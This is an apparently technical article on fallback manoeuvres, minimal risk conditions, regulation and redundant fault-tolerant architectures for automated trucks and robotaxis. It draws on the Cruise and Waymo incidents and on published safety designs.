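Pulling over can itself cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with her pinned between its wheels. It dragged her 20 feet (about 6 m), and she suffered severe injuries.

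Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the root cause. Exponent's report, as described in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, found that three errors led the vehicle to move on instead of making an emergency stop. The vehicle failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own location wrong.

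*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, which Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a collision detection subsystem that chose what the vehicle did after a crash. In many cases the vehicle would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, the subsystem could choose to pull over when the vehicle should have remained stationary, for instance after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path.

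The published technical account comes from Cruise and firms it paid. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, cautions that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed Cruise's response to the crash, counted both Cruise and GM as clients, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. These concerns matter most for the question of who knew what and when. They matter less for the sequence of the manoeuvre, because Cruise had little to gain from describing a defect in its own software.

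A broken part was not the cause in any of these accounts. Clearing the lane is a sensible default after a minor bump, but it depends on knowing what the vehicle has hit and where that person or object is now, and a crash can make that information unreliable. A more cautious policy would keep the vehicle still after any collision until its sensors or a person confirmed that nobody was underneath or nearby. On a fast motorway, that rule would sometimes leave a vehicle stopped in traffic after a trivial scrape. Engineers can reduce this conflict by making the rule depend on the road, since pedestrians are common on city streets and rare on motorways.

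In the other case, on 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and stayed there. Waymo said that its vehicles treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that the outage produced so many requests at once that replies came late. Because the vehicles were working, a policy triggered by faults would not have covered the situation. Such a stop is harmless for one car, but many cars stopping at once obstructed traffic across the city.

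Stops with causes outside the vehicle may well outnumber those that follow a fault. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists 27 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. Only three (faulty hardware, a software error and a failed power supply) are plainly faults within the vehicle. Others include fog, ice, roadworks, lost radio contact, a crash and interference by passengers. The list doesn't include how often each occurs. But an operator who counts every stranded vehicle as a failure of the safety policy, or every stop as a success, will learn little about how well the policy handles faults.

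### Weighing the drive against the stop

Stopping at once and driving to a safer place each carry a risk, and a designer has to add up both parts. For a single event,

$$R = R_{move} + r_{stop}\, T$$

where $R_{move}$ is the risk of the manoeuvre, $r_{stop}$ is the risk per hour of standing in the chosen place and $T$ is the time until someone moves the vehicle. Suppose that stopping in lane costs 1 unit of risk for the manoeuvre and 20 units per hour afterwards, while reaching the shoulder costs 4 units and then 2 per hour. These figures are invented, but they show how the answer turns on $T$. The two options are equal at ten minutes. If help always came sooner, the truck should stop in lane, and if help took half an hour it should make for the shoulder, with a total of 5 units against 11.

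Nobody has good values for these quantities. Ackermann found that research lacked common definitions and measures for judging a stopping place, and did not adequately address how to weigh the risk of stopping there against the risk of getting there. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work that would also count how often a vehicle performs such manoeuvres. A policy that sends trucks to the shoulder for every doubtful sensor reading can create more total risk than one that accepts a slightly worse stop on rare occasions.

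The designer must also decide when the manoeuvre has to begin. *The Safety Shell* (2023) defines the "last safe intervention time" as the time left before the vehicle must start an emergency response to avoid all the unreasonable risk it can predict. The calculation assumes that the vehicle follows its present path until then. If no available response removes the risk, the time is zero.

This lets the vehicle wait before stopping. A truck with a failed radar and eight seconds to spare might use five of them to leave the left lane or get past a junction. But the estimate depends on the truck's remaining perception, so after a sensor fault the truck may overestimate how long it has. A policy can compensate by requiring a larger margin in the affected modes, though the truck will then stop in poor places more often.

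*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre might itself cause a collision when other road users break the rules the planner assumes they will follow. For example, if a driver is tailgating the truck, braking harder shortens the stop but leaves that driver less time to react.

### Whether a stopped vehicle is safe

Engineers disagree on whether reaching a minimal risk condition makes a vehicle safe. The 2026 review of contingency planning defines minimal risk conditions mathematically as a subset of safe states, and requires the vehicle to obey the safety constraints on the way to one. Stolte and colleagues hold that a minimal risk condition can be unsafe, and they trace the disagreement to the standards. A draft of ISO 21448, the standard on performance limitations, equated minimal risk conditions with safe states, while the technical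 report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them.

If every minimal risk condition is safe by definition, the safety case (the manufacturer's argued evidence that the vehicle is safe enough) can end once a truck has stopped, even in the left lane. If a minimal risk condition may be unsafe, the designer still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable or that someone will reduce it soon. The second reading fits the evidence better. Kröger and Brettin note that even a stop on the shoulder may not stay safe as traffic changes, and in their examples a lane stop on a motorway requires immediate action.

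They also draw a conclusion that would affect route planning. If a manoeuvre after a fault on some stretch of road would leave the vehicle in an unacceptable position that nobody could resolve, perhaps the vehicle should not drive there at all, even though it can handle the stretch when it has no fault. A motorway tunnel without refuges might then fall outside the ODD of a truck that can only stop in its lane.

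Definitions also differ on who performs the manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) compares them. SAE's scale assigns the manoeuvre to a user or the ADS. ISO 21448 does not specify who performs it, and ISO 23793-1 expressly makes it a function within the ADS and rules out a dedicated system. Ackermann's Safe Halt is separate from the main driving functions, and Brettin and colleagues argue for a dedicated system.

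There is a strong case for separating the stopping function from the ADS, because a fault that disables the ADS may also disable a stopping function that shares its sensors or computer. Separation requires extra hardware, and how much depends largely on the chosen manoeuvre. The standard's wording does not necessarily forbid this design in practice, since a manufacturer could count the separate function as part of a larger ADS. However, one company could then describe the function as part of the ADS while another describes the same hardware as separate from it.

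According to Brettin and colleagues, SAE distinguishes achieving a minimal risk condition from a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in lane. A fleet's statistics could therefore show few failed fallbacks simply because the operator had classified awkward stops as failure mitigation.

### Moving off again

Much of the literature covers events only until the vehicle stops. Kröger and Brettin examine what happens next for privately used cars. A remote intervention operator, a trained person in a control centre, has to find out why the car stopped, check its condition and decide whether it should stay, return to traffic or drive with reduced capability to a better place.

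An operator has strong reason to move a car that has stopped in a motorway lane, but the connection could drop halfway, the fault could make the car swerve into the next lane, and drivers who have adjusted to a stationary car may not expect it to start. The operator has more time if the car is on the shoulder. It may be safer to leave even a fully recovered car there, because it would have to merge from a standstill into fast traffic. In town the speed differences are smaller, and an operator can more often leave the car at the kerb until a mechanic arrives.

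Kröger and Brettin worked through five causes using flow charts of yes-or-no questions, in two sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. In most cases the vehicle could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or outside what it was designed to do, which raises the question of whether someone outside should monitor it continuously. Many sequences ended with a temporary return to traffic, sometimes with part of the system still defective, which adds to the operator's responsibility. The charts can be used to find gaps in procedure but not to rank the choices, because they include no probabilities.

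A remote operator also depends on a radio link. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated vehicle that requests help at roadworks it cannot handle, and a remote operator then steers it through. If the link fails in the roadworks, the operator can no longer control the vehicle, and the automated driving system is outside the conditions it was designed for. The vehicle might hit a worker or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. The manufacturer cannot eliminate this problem by adding a second modem, because it does not control the masts or the network load.

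Brettin and colleagues propose to allow teleoperation only where a dedicated system on board can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the link drops. Some of them had earlier simulated the simpler fallback of stopping in a straight line, on an urban road with another vehicle following. They varied the braking rate and the follower's reaction time, and concluded that it could be unsafe under their assumptions. The proposal would make teleoperation less appealing, since it would rule out many of the awkward places where operators most want remote help. But the safety argument would rest on equipment the manufacturer controls. Any policy entry that relies on calling a remote operator would also need to specify a manoeuvre in case the call drops.

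### What the law requires

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request, although it may start at once after a severe failure. The system slows the car within its lane and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The regulation first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, but an amended version has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023. A car stopped in a lane is far more dangerous when traffic is moving at these higher speeds.

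EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs fully automated vehicles and is closer to the case of the empty truck. Ackermann reproduces the July 2022 draft, which the European Commission adopted that August. The vehicle must perform the manoeuvre when it reaches the limits of its ODD or a failure prevents it from driving. It must stop in the "safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road, and again aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder after a severe failure, and it must signal its intention to occupants and other road users.

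Since 2021, German law has likewise required a driverless vehicle to stop in the safest place it can reach and switch on its hazard lights. Ackermann points out that neither text requires the place to be safe in the engineering sense of posing no unreasonable risk. A truck that stopped in a live lane could satisfy the wording if it could not reach a safer place.

The rules on resuming a trip after a stop are less settled. Under the EU regulation, a vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. The ISO standard is stricter and, according to Kröger and Brettin, always requires human interaction before operation resumes. They find no detailed procedure in the EU, German or Swiss rules for getting a defective vehicle off the road. The EU leaves those instructions to the manufacturer's operating manual.

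Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving took effect in March 2025. According to Kröger and Brettin, under both the German and Swiss rules the remote operator checks the manoeuvre the vehicle proposes to resume driving, and accepts it or chooses among several. German operators must also suggest an alternative if the vehicle requests one. In Switzerland, if the ADS cannot move off on its own, only a driver at the scene may move the vehicle. A Swiss truck stranded in a live lane may therefore have to wait for someone to reach it, which lengthens $T$ and strengthens the case for a policy that gets the truck to the shoulder before it stops.

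A UN working party has drafted global rules for automated driving systems in general, which were due for a vote in June 2026. The rules rely largely on the manufacturer's safety case and safety management. Kröger and Brettin note that the United States relies on voluntary self-assessment by manufacturers, although authorities can still act after an incident. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. The department said this was partly because Cruise had failed to disclose that its vehicle had moved forward again and dragged the woman.

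## Dividing the work between the main channel and its backups

Whichever stop a policy prescribes, some part of the truck must still be able to carry it out. If the main planning computer fails, another part has to detect the failure, disconnect that computer from the controls and drive the truck to the shoulder. Engineers have several standard layouts for dividing these jobs, and we can compare them by following the same two failures through each. In the first, a silent failure, the main computer loses power at 80 km/h and stops sending commands. In the second, an erratic failure, a memory error shifts the planned path, and the main computer keeps sending commands that steer the truck towards a car in the next lane.

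### A supervisor beside the nominal channel

Törngren and colleagues propose a layout in which a nominal channel and a supervisor channel both send steering, braking and drive commands to a switch. The switch normally passes on the nominal channel's commands. The supervisor has two parts that share sensors. One looks for critical errors in the nominal channel and operates the switch. The other is a reduced version of the nominal channel that continuously plans safety manoeuvres so that it can take over as soon as the switch moves.

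The nominal channel continually sends the supervisor the status of its sensors and self-tests, the objects it has detected and its planned path. The supervisor also has reliable sensors of its own, which could be developed from those in today's emergency braking systems.

If the main computer loses power, the supervisor's detecting half detects the loss and moves the switch, and its driving half takes the truck to the shoulder. The shifted path is harder to detect. The main channel's own checks may find the memory error and report it, in which case the supervisor takes over. The supervisor can also compare the planned path with the truck's actual movement, but the two match when the truck accurately follows a bad plan. The supervisor must then use its own sensors to detect that the truck is getting too close to the car.

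Törngren and colleagues divide the detection work as follows (the table merges their separate rows for random hardware faults and systematic faults).

| Source of danger | Nominal channel | Supervisor | Work at design time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other traffic | Detects | None | Choose functions for estimating risk |
| Faults in the platform | Detects | None | Build in detection and handling |
| Faults in the nominal channel | Internal checks | Safety limits | Ensure independence, remove design mistakes |
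| Faults in the supervisor | Missing live signal | Internal checks | Add redundancy as needed, follow best practice |
| Common-cause faults | None | None | Follow best practice, avoid harmful interactions |
| Performance limitations of the nominal channel | Open question | Open question | Perhaps add functions like emergency braking to the supervisor |
| Performance limitations of the supervisor | Open question | Open question | Minimise missed objects and false alarms |

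The measures in the row for supervisor faults only partly solve the problem of monitoring the supervisor itself. If the supervisor crashes, its live signal stops, and the nominal channel can bring the truck to a minimal risk condition. If the supervisor keeps sending the signal while its safety limits are wrong, only its internal checks can reveal the fault. Limits that are too loose cause no trouble in normal driving, so the fault may stay hidden until the nominal channel also fails. Törngren and colleagues treat the live signal as a cheap option and a redundant supervisor as a more expensive one.

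### The Simplex pattern

This design extends Simplex, a control pattern that Lui Sha described in 2001. In Simplex, a complex, high-performance controller runs the machine while a simple, thoroughly checked controller stands by. At design time, engineers work out the set of states from which the simple controller can recover. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the machine is about to leave that set.

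The monitor doesn't have to diagnose the fault, because it switches to the simple controller whenever the machine nears the edge of the set, whether a silent controller let it drift there or an erratic one drove it there. A timer can catch the silent failure sooner. For road vehicles, the weakness is that engineers must know in advance which states matter. Törngren and colleagues call this a closed-world assumption and relax it, because traffic produces situations that nobody has listed.

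In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) apply the pattern to one error, the failure to detect an obstacle. They chose it because public investigations of several fatal crashes involving automated control describe obstacles that the vehicle missed or ignored. The main driving software uses neural networks. A simpler program runs beside it, grouping lidar points by geometry and checking whether the networks have missed anything the vehicle could hit. It doesn't classify the obstacle, since a vehicle can avoid an object without knowing what it is.

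Because the checking program uses explicit geometry, engineers can calculate what it is certain to detect. In the simplest version of the rule, it detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ whenever

$$y \geq ax + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the lidar. Suppose $a$ is 0.005 and $b$ is zero (invented values). The program then detects a 10 cm obstacle within 20 m. A truck that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 43 km/h. At higher speeds the guarantee covers only taller obstacles. The rule also holds only under stated constraints, and Bansal and colleagues assume that messages between the parts always arrive on time and intact.

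### Three channels and a vote

The other common layouts come from the Safety & Architecture working group of The Autonomous, an industry network that TTTech Auto started in 2019. The group published its first report in late 2023. In *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) model four of the group's reference layouts for a level 4 motorway vehicle.

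In triple modular redundancy, three channels each do the whole job, from sensing to issuing commands. They send their commands to two identical voters, which look for commands similar enough to count as agreeing.

| Commands that reach the voters | What the truck does |
|---|---|
| All three agree | Follows the agreed command |
| Two agree, and the third differs or is missing | Follows the two that agree |
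| All three differ | Carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre |
| Two arrive and differ | Carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre |
| Only one arrives | Follows that command |
| None arrives | Carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre |

If one channel loses power, the voters use the remaining two and the truck drives on. If one channel steers towards the next lane, the other two outvote it. The truck doesn't need to switch to a backup because all three channels are already driving. Later faults are dangerous because two erratic channels that make the same mistake form a majority. A lone surviving channel can't be checked against another, so if it becomes erratic, the truck follows its wrong commands.

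Fu and colleagues note that aircraft such as the Boeing 777 use this layout, but that developers consider three full channels too expensive for automated driving. Their cheaper alternative combines the nominal channel with the simpler safety channel and an emergency channel that uses no sensors and only stops the vehicle. Voting also leaves no obvious place for a safety policy. The voters can only pass on a command or trigger the stored stop, so each of the three channels would need its own copy of a rule such as "keep right at 60 km/h".

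### Doer, checker and fallback

The remaining layouts give each part a different job. A doer drives, a checker checks whether the doer's plans are safe, and a fallback channel brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. A selector, the simple part nearest the actuators, determines which commands reach them. The working group judged layouts by availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and how they handle performance limitations. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), the layouts the group found most suitable combine a doer, a checker and a fallback.

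Hermann Kopetz's version divides these jobs by channel. The main system and the fallback both send commands to a monitor and to a duplicated decision system. The monitor compares each planned path with its own model of the surroundings. The decision system also forwards the commands it receives to the monitor, so the monitor can detect a faulty channel that sends different commands to each.

The layered version pairs each of two systems with a safety gate that checks only that system. The primary system handles normal driving, and the "safing" system handles the stop. Two priority selectors use the primary system's commands unless its gate rejects them. This design needs four complex parts, one more than Kopetz's, but the failure of one gate disables only one layer.

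*AD-EYE* (Mohan and Törngren, 2019) describes a case study in which a nominal channel handles the trip, while a safety channel looks only a short time ahead and aims to stop the vehicle as safely as possible. In Drago and colleagues' model, Channel 1 does the normal driving. Channel 2a monitors conditions and the health of the platform and continually updates an operating envelope. Channel 2b drives the fallback manoeuvre along paths that engineers have validated in advance.

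| Event | By channel | By layer | AD-EYE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main channel goes silent | Decision system switches to the fallback | Selectors switch to the safing system | Selectors switch to Channel 2b |
| Main channel sends wrong commands | Monitor rejects them, decision system switches to the fallback | Primary gate rejects them, selectors switch to the safing system | Channel 2a detects a breach of the envelope, selectors switch to Channel 2b |
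| Fallback goes silent | Main system drives to a minimal risk condition | Truck carries on with its trip | Channel 1 drives to a minimal risk condition |
| Main channel's checker goes silent | Truck carries out the stored stop | Safing system takes over | Truck carries out the stored stop |

AD-EYE suits a safety policy best because its envelope can change after a fault while the main channel keeps driving. If the front radar fails, Channel 2a could shrink the envelope to the right-hand lane at up to 60 km/h. Channel 1 would also need the new limits, or its next overtaking manoeuvre would breach them and trigger a switch to Channel 2b. A monitor that only accepts or rejects paths could apply the same limits, but engineers would have to add them to its rules.

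Manufacturers don't always follow these layouts exactly. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a two-channel BMW system undergoing road tests, in which either channel can drive the vehicle. The fallback channel has its own sensors and a single computer for driving strategy, and it stands by while the nominal channel drives.

### When two healthy channels disagree

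Suppose a stationary van partly blocks the truck's lane. One channel plans to pass it on the left and the other plans to stop behind it. Both plans are safe, but comparing them shows a large difference. Averaging them would be worse than following either one, because the truck would move partly out of its lane and stop beside the van, with its trailer across both lanes.

In a panel discussion reported in TTTech Auto's *We need to have redundancy*, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University says that comparing two channels fails for many driving functions because they have no single right answer. He prefers a doer and a checker, because the checker only has to decide whether one plan meets its acceptance criteria. Passing the van and stopping behind it can both meet those criteria.

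Voting has this problem even with three channels. Engineers give the channels different software so that they don't all make the same mistakes, but this makes fault-free channels more likely to choose different plans. Drago and colleagues therefore include in their model a rate at which fault-free channels disagree. If no two channels agree, the truck stops even though nothing is broken.

Some designers let the vehicle keep driving when its channels disagree. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) rests on the hypothesis that performance limitations affect very different channels at different moments. If so, the vehicle could switch to a channel that is currently working well instead of stopping. *The Safety Shell* uses similar reasoning in its arbitration scheme for several channels. In its numerical case studies, the scheme was at least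 as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more of the time. However, the arbitrator has to judge which channel is right, which is much harder than passing on approved commands.

In *System Architecture and Application-Specific Verification Method for Fault-Tolerant Automated Driving System*, Mehmed, Steiner and colleagues use a "safety co-pilot" to coordinate two or more redundant systems through checks specific to driving. They report a first experimental proof of concept.

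### Why the selector is simple and comes in pairs

All commands pass through the selector, so a single selector that lost power would cut off three healthy channels. Drago and colleagues therefore give every layout two identical selectors or voters working in parallel. If both fail, the vehicle carries out the stored stop, which can also fail in their model.

Two copies of the selector are enough only if a faulty one goes silent. If one could send wrong commands, the actuators would receive two conflicting sets and would need another selector to choose between them. Engineers avoid this problem by making the selector simple enough to verify completely. Drago and colleagues assume that simple parts fail only silently, while complex parts may also produce wrong output.

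In TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, Wilfried Steiner of TTTech Labs explains how hardware can support this assumption. Two processors run in lockstep, performing the same steps at the same time, and the unit shuts down if their results differ. Lockstep doesn't catch design mistakes, because both processors would produce the same wrong result. Trusting the selector therefore requires verifying its logic as well as duplicating its hardware.

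### How common causes defeat redundancy

Redundancy protects the truck only against faults that do not strike both channels together. The channels may share a power supply, a network, a sensor, a mounting bracket or a maintenance mistake. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety work at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a simple model of the effect. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the chances that each channel fails independently when needed, and $q_{cc}$ is the chance that a common cause disables both, then the chance of losing both is

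$$P = q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2$$

If two channels each fail independently in one out of 10,000 situations that need them, both fail together in one out of 100 million. A common cause that disables both in only one out of a million situations makes joint failure about 100 times as likely.

Testing the channels separately would hardly reveal the common cause, which adds only one failure per million situations to each channel's own 100 per million. Engineers would like to test them separately because about 30,000 situations without a failure are enough to show a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, while showing one in 100 million takes about 300 million. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out this way of dividing a target between channels, requires an analysis of their independence, and offers a statistical model that allows for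 sensor errors that occur together.

Some common causes of failure lie outside the vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a vehicle whose steering control fails on a slippery road. The backup plan is to brake to a stop, but the slippery surface also reduces braking, so the vehicle may crash even though the fallback worked as designed.

### How much independence engineers can show

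Engineers can largely separate the channels' electronics by using different computers, power supplies and networks, and then examine what the channels still share. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* says that technical measures can often prevent hardware and software faults from spreading from one part to another. Using different kinds of sensors can reduce the shared influences that limit performance, but not remove them entirely. Heavy rain, for instance, hampers both cameras and lidar.

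Using different software in the backups helps less than it might appear. Bansal and colleagues advocate different algorithms for the same function because identical copies share every algorithmic mistake. But Törngren and colleagues note that US aviation guidance discourages relying mainly on several independently written versions of a program, because the reliability they add is hard to measure.

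Sharing information between the channels creates another dependence. A supervisor that uses the nominal channel's list of nearby objects can check that channel more closely, but if the list omits a car, the supervisor may miss it too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proposes that the safety layer may use a function of the main software if errors in that function cannot spread to the function the safety layer is checking. For example, lane detection can help check obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output. The vehicle also needs correct lane detection to drive safely whether or not the safety layer uses it, so sharing it does not weaken the original guarantee.

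The working group named sufficient independence as a key challenge when engineers implement a layout in hardware and software. By late 2024, one of its three follow-on topics was how to argue for independence.

### Splitting a strict requirement

Independence also decides how rigorously engineers must develop each channel. Under ISO 26262, they may use ASIL decomposition, which assigns a strict safety requirement to two parts and lowers the level for one or both. Each part must be able to meet the requirement on its own, and the two must be sufficiently independent. ISO (2018) covers decomposition and the analysis of dependent failures in the same part of the standard. The standard permits these splits:

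| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, or B and B |
| C | B and A |
| B | A and A |
| Any level | The same level and QM |

QM (quality management) means ordinary development processes with no ASIL. If the requirement that the truck must never steer into an occupied lane is rated ASIL D, the standard allows the doer to be QM as long as an independent ASIL D checker can block every command that would violate it. The doer contains the neural networks and most of the software, so the split removes the strictest demands from the part least able to meet them.

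*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* includes concepts that divide the work differently. One has three voting paths at ASIL B. Another pairs a full-featured path at QM with a reduced safety path at ASIL D.

According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), if the parts that share a split requirement are not sufficiently independent, both must meet the original ASIL. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) adds that the method addresses systematic failures and was never meant to lower the hardware requirements for random failures, and that some companies apply it in ways that don't fully match its intent. The hardware must therefore still meet the ASIL D target of $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, even when the doer is rated QM.

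Blocking a wrong command also leaves the truck moving at 80 km/h with nothing driving it. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* explains that the standard tacitly assumes a function is safe once it is switched off, which is untrue for an automated vehicle. The checker is responsible for blocking dangerous commands, but the fallback is responsible for keeping the truck under control. If the QM doer fails often, the truck will often depend on the fallback.

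Mohan and Törngren found in industrial projects that matching safety requirements to the parts of a real vehicle is straightforward in theory but not in practice. One of their examples is a truck that already has a front camera for emergency braking. Reusing the camera saves money, but the new system is limited to its field of view. If both the nominal channel and the supervisor used it, they would also share its blind spots, which would weaken the argument for a lower ASIL.

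### What a simple supervisor cannot see

The case for splitting requirements assumes that a checker can be much simpler than the doer, but a checker that judges a path needs its own picture of the road, which is one of the hardest parts of driving to build. Drago and colleagues class the monitor, the safety gates and Channel 2a as complex parts that can fail erratically, and only the selectors and voters as simple. Steiner likewise allows the monitor to fail in any way. Developing such a checker to ASIL D could bring back much of the difficulty that the split was meant to remove.

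*Perception Simplex* avoids this by giving the checker a narrower job. Its guarantee covers only obstacles that the main software misses, not a cyclist whom the software sees but wrongly expects to go straight, or a lane marking that it misreads. Bansal and colleagues designed the system so that engineers can add checks for other errors, but each check needs its own verifiable algorithm.

A checker will also reject some good plans. Because it has fewer sensors than the nominal channel, it may mistake spray for an obstacle and order the truck to brake when the nominal channel detects a clear road. Törngren and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a supervisor cannot overcome all the nominal channel's limitations. They expect a tightly controlled ODD to make the supervisor's task easier, because fewer kinds of dangerous event can occur. For example, a truck confined to motorways rarely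 encounters pedestrians, so its supervisor mainly has to monitor vehicles, lanes and debris.

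## Writing the rules that switch the vehicle between modes

The layout of channels determines which parts can drive the truck, and the policy determines which of them does so at any moment. Engineers can write this part of a policy as a set of modes, a set of triggers and a table of permitted transitions. A mode states who controls the vehicle and what the vehicle may do. A trigger is an event that a monitor reports, such as a missing heartbeat. The table gives the next mode for each mode and trigger, so it is a function

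$$\delta : M \times E \to M$$

where $M$ is the set of modes and $E$ the set of triggers. Writing the policy this way exposes omissions, because any pair without an entry is an event for which nobody has decided what the truck should do.

The shortest useful table has two modes and one rule. Kodiak Robotics, a developer of driverless trucks, demonstrated such a policy publicly in 2022. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Develops Failsafe to Guide Autonomous Trucks Out of Traffic* (2022), the driving system checks more than 1,000 safety-critical processes and components ten times a second. If any critical component leaves its acceptable range, the truck pulls over to the side of the road. Kodiak says its planner computes both normal and fallback paths, so the truck has a plan ready when a fault appears.

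If the vehicle always responds to a fault by pulling over, the policy is easy to check, and the monitors don't need to identify the exact fault. But pulling over requires sensing, steering and braking, and a second fault may disable one of them before the vehicle reaches the shoulder. A policy that accounts for this needs more modes.

### Layers that monitor each other

Fu and colleagues give the fullest published example. Their policy has a Nominal mode and four degraded modes, called Detour, Comfort Stop, Safe Stop and Emergency Stop. The vehicle can move from one degraded mode to another because another fault may occur while it is looking for a safe place to stop. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier design whose developers noted that this search could take several minutes.

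The modes rely on what Fu and colleagues call a distributed safety mechanism. The monitors run on several computers and publish their findings as messages to other parts, so the design has no central fault manager whose failure could stop all the monitoring. One layer drives, and the three monitoring layers described earlier check it and each other.

The function layer contains the driving software, from perception to control. It runs in virtual machines, which are isolated compartments within a computer. The main computer controls the vehicle, and other computers support it. The computers communicate over a primary network.

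Each virtual machine also contains a function monitor, which checks the timing and content of the sensor data and the driving software's messages. It checks whether the vehicle is still inside its ODD, too. The monitor has fast, detailed access because it runs next to the driving software, but a fault in the virtual machine can disable both.

Each computer has a computer monitor outside these compartments. It checks the function monitors, the hardware and the software that keeps the compartments apart, and it can shut off a virtual machine. The main computer's monitor also checks the other computers and the top layer. It needs fully working driving software to keep the vehicle driving; otherwise, it can only order the brakes to stop the vehicle.

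The top layer is a safety controller, a separate computer that checks the main computer, the networks, the actuators and the power supply. It has its own safety sensors and a secondary network to the actuators, so it can steer and brake without the main computer. It can also cut the main computer's power.

| Mode | Trigger | Who controls the vehicle | Sensors in use | Next modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
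| Nominal | None | Driving software on the main computer | Main sensors, with the safety sensors on standby | Detour, Comfort Stop, Safe Stop |
| Detour | Fault in the safety controller or its sensors | Main computer, with its driving software intact | Main sensors | Emergency Stop |
| Comfort Stop | Fault in a main sensor, the driving software or a function monitor, or departure from the ODD | Safety controller | Safety sensors | Safe Stop, Emergency Stop |
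| Safe Stop | Fault in the main computer's monitor or the primary network | Safety controller, after cutting the main computer's power | Safety sensors | None |
| Emergency Stop | Further fault during Detour, or failure of the safety controller during Comfort Stop | Main computer's monitor | None | None |

In Detour the vehicle drives to the nearest repair shop in normal comfort. In Comfort Stop it pulls over gently. In Safe Stop it pulls over quickly, or stops in its lane if necessary. In Emergency Stop it brakes blind.

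The choice of mode depends more on which parts still work than on how serious the fault is. A truck in Detour drives as well as before, but it has lost the channel that could have pulled it over, so its only remaining backup is to brake blindly. Designers disagree about what it should do next. Among the layouts Drago and colleagues model, Kopetz's restricts the main system to minimal risk manoeuvres once the fallback has failed, while the layered one lets the truck finish its trip. Detour is a compromise between the two.

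Mohan reports that the case studies by Scania's architects called for several types of minimal risk condition, depending on factors such as the vehicle's speed, its position on the road and how far the system could still degrade. The architects also found that many faults need similar behaviour, so they defined each shared behaviour once as a sub-goal and rewrote the goal for each failure as a sequence of sub-goals. For example, "slow down" followed by "stop in lane" could serve one failure, and "slow down" followed by "pull over" another. Engineers then have fewer pieces to build and test than there are entries in the policy.

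### Three faults in a row

Fu and colleagues work through a case in which three parts fail one after another. First, a main sensor fails erratically and sends arbitrary data to the driving software, which computes wrong commands from it. The design allows some of these commands to reach the actuators, as long as a monitor suppresses them before they can violate a safety goal.

The function monitor detects the bad sensor but fails before it can report the fault. The computer monitor detects that the function monitor is malfunctioning and shuts off its virtual machine. The driving software runs in the same virtual machine, so the wrong commands stop too. The computer monitor then reports the shutdown to the safety controller, which switches to Comfort Stop and starts to pull over using its own sensors.

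The main computer's monitor sends the safety controller questions that it must answer correctly and in time. The safety controller stops answering while the vehicle is still moving, so the monitor switches to Emergency Stop and commands the brakes to stop the vehicle as quickly as possible.

The vehicle responds correctly to the sensor fault even though no working part has information about it. Shutting off a whole compartment removes any error inside it, including undiagnosed ones. But it also shuts off working software, so one faulty monitor is enough to end the trip.

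The order of the faults also matters. If the safety controller had failed first, the truck would have been in Detour, driving comfortably to the repair shop, when the sensor failed, and that one additional fault would have led to blind braking.

### Leaving the ODD with nothing broken

A second example involves no malfunction. Conditions change while the vehicle is in Nominal mode, and the function monitor uses dedicated sensors to detect that the vehicle has left its ODD. Outside the ODD, the main channel can no longer guarantee adequate performance, partly because neural networks may work well in some conditions and badly in others. The vehicle therefore switches to Comfort Stop, as it would after a main sensor failure.

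Using one transition for both cases keeps the table short and lets the policy respond to some performance limitations before they cause an error. But Comfort Stop depends on the simpler safety channel. If heavy snow took the truck out of its ODD, it may impair the safety sensors too. The designers would have to show that the safety channel can pull over in conditions somewhat worse than those the main channel is allowed to drive in. An earlier trigger would help, because the truck would have better sensor data if it started to pull over while the snow was still light.

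### Limits that tighten after a fault

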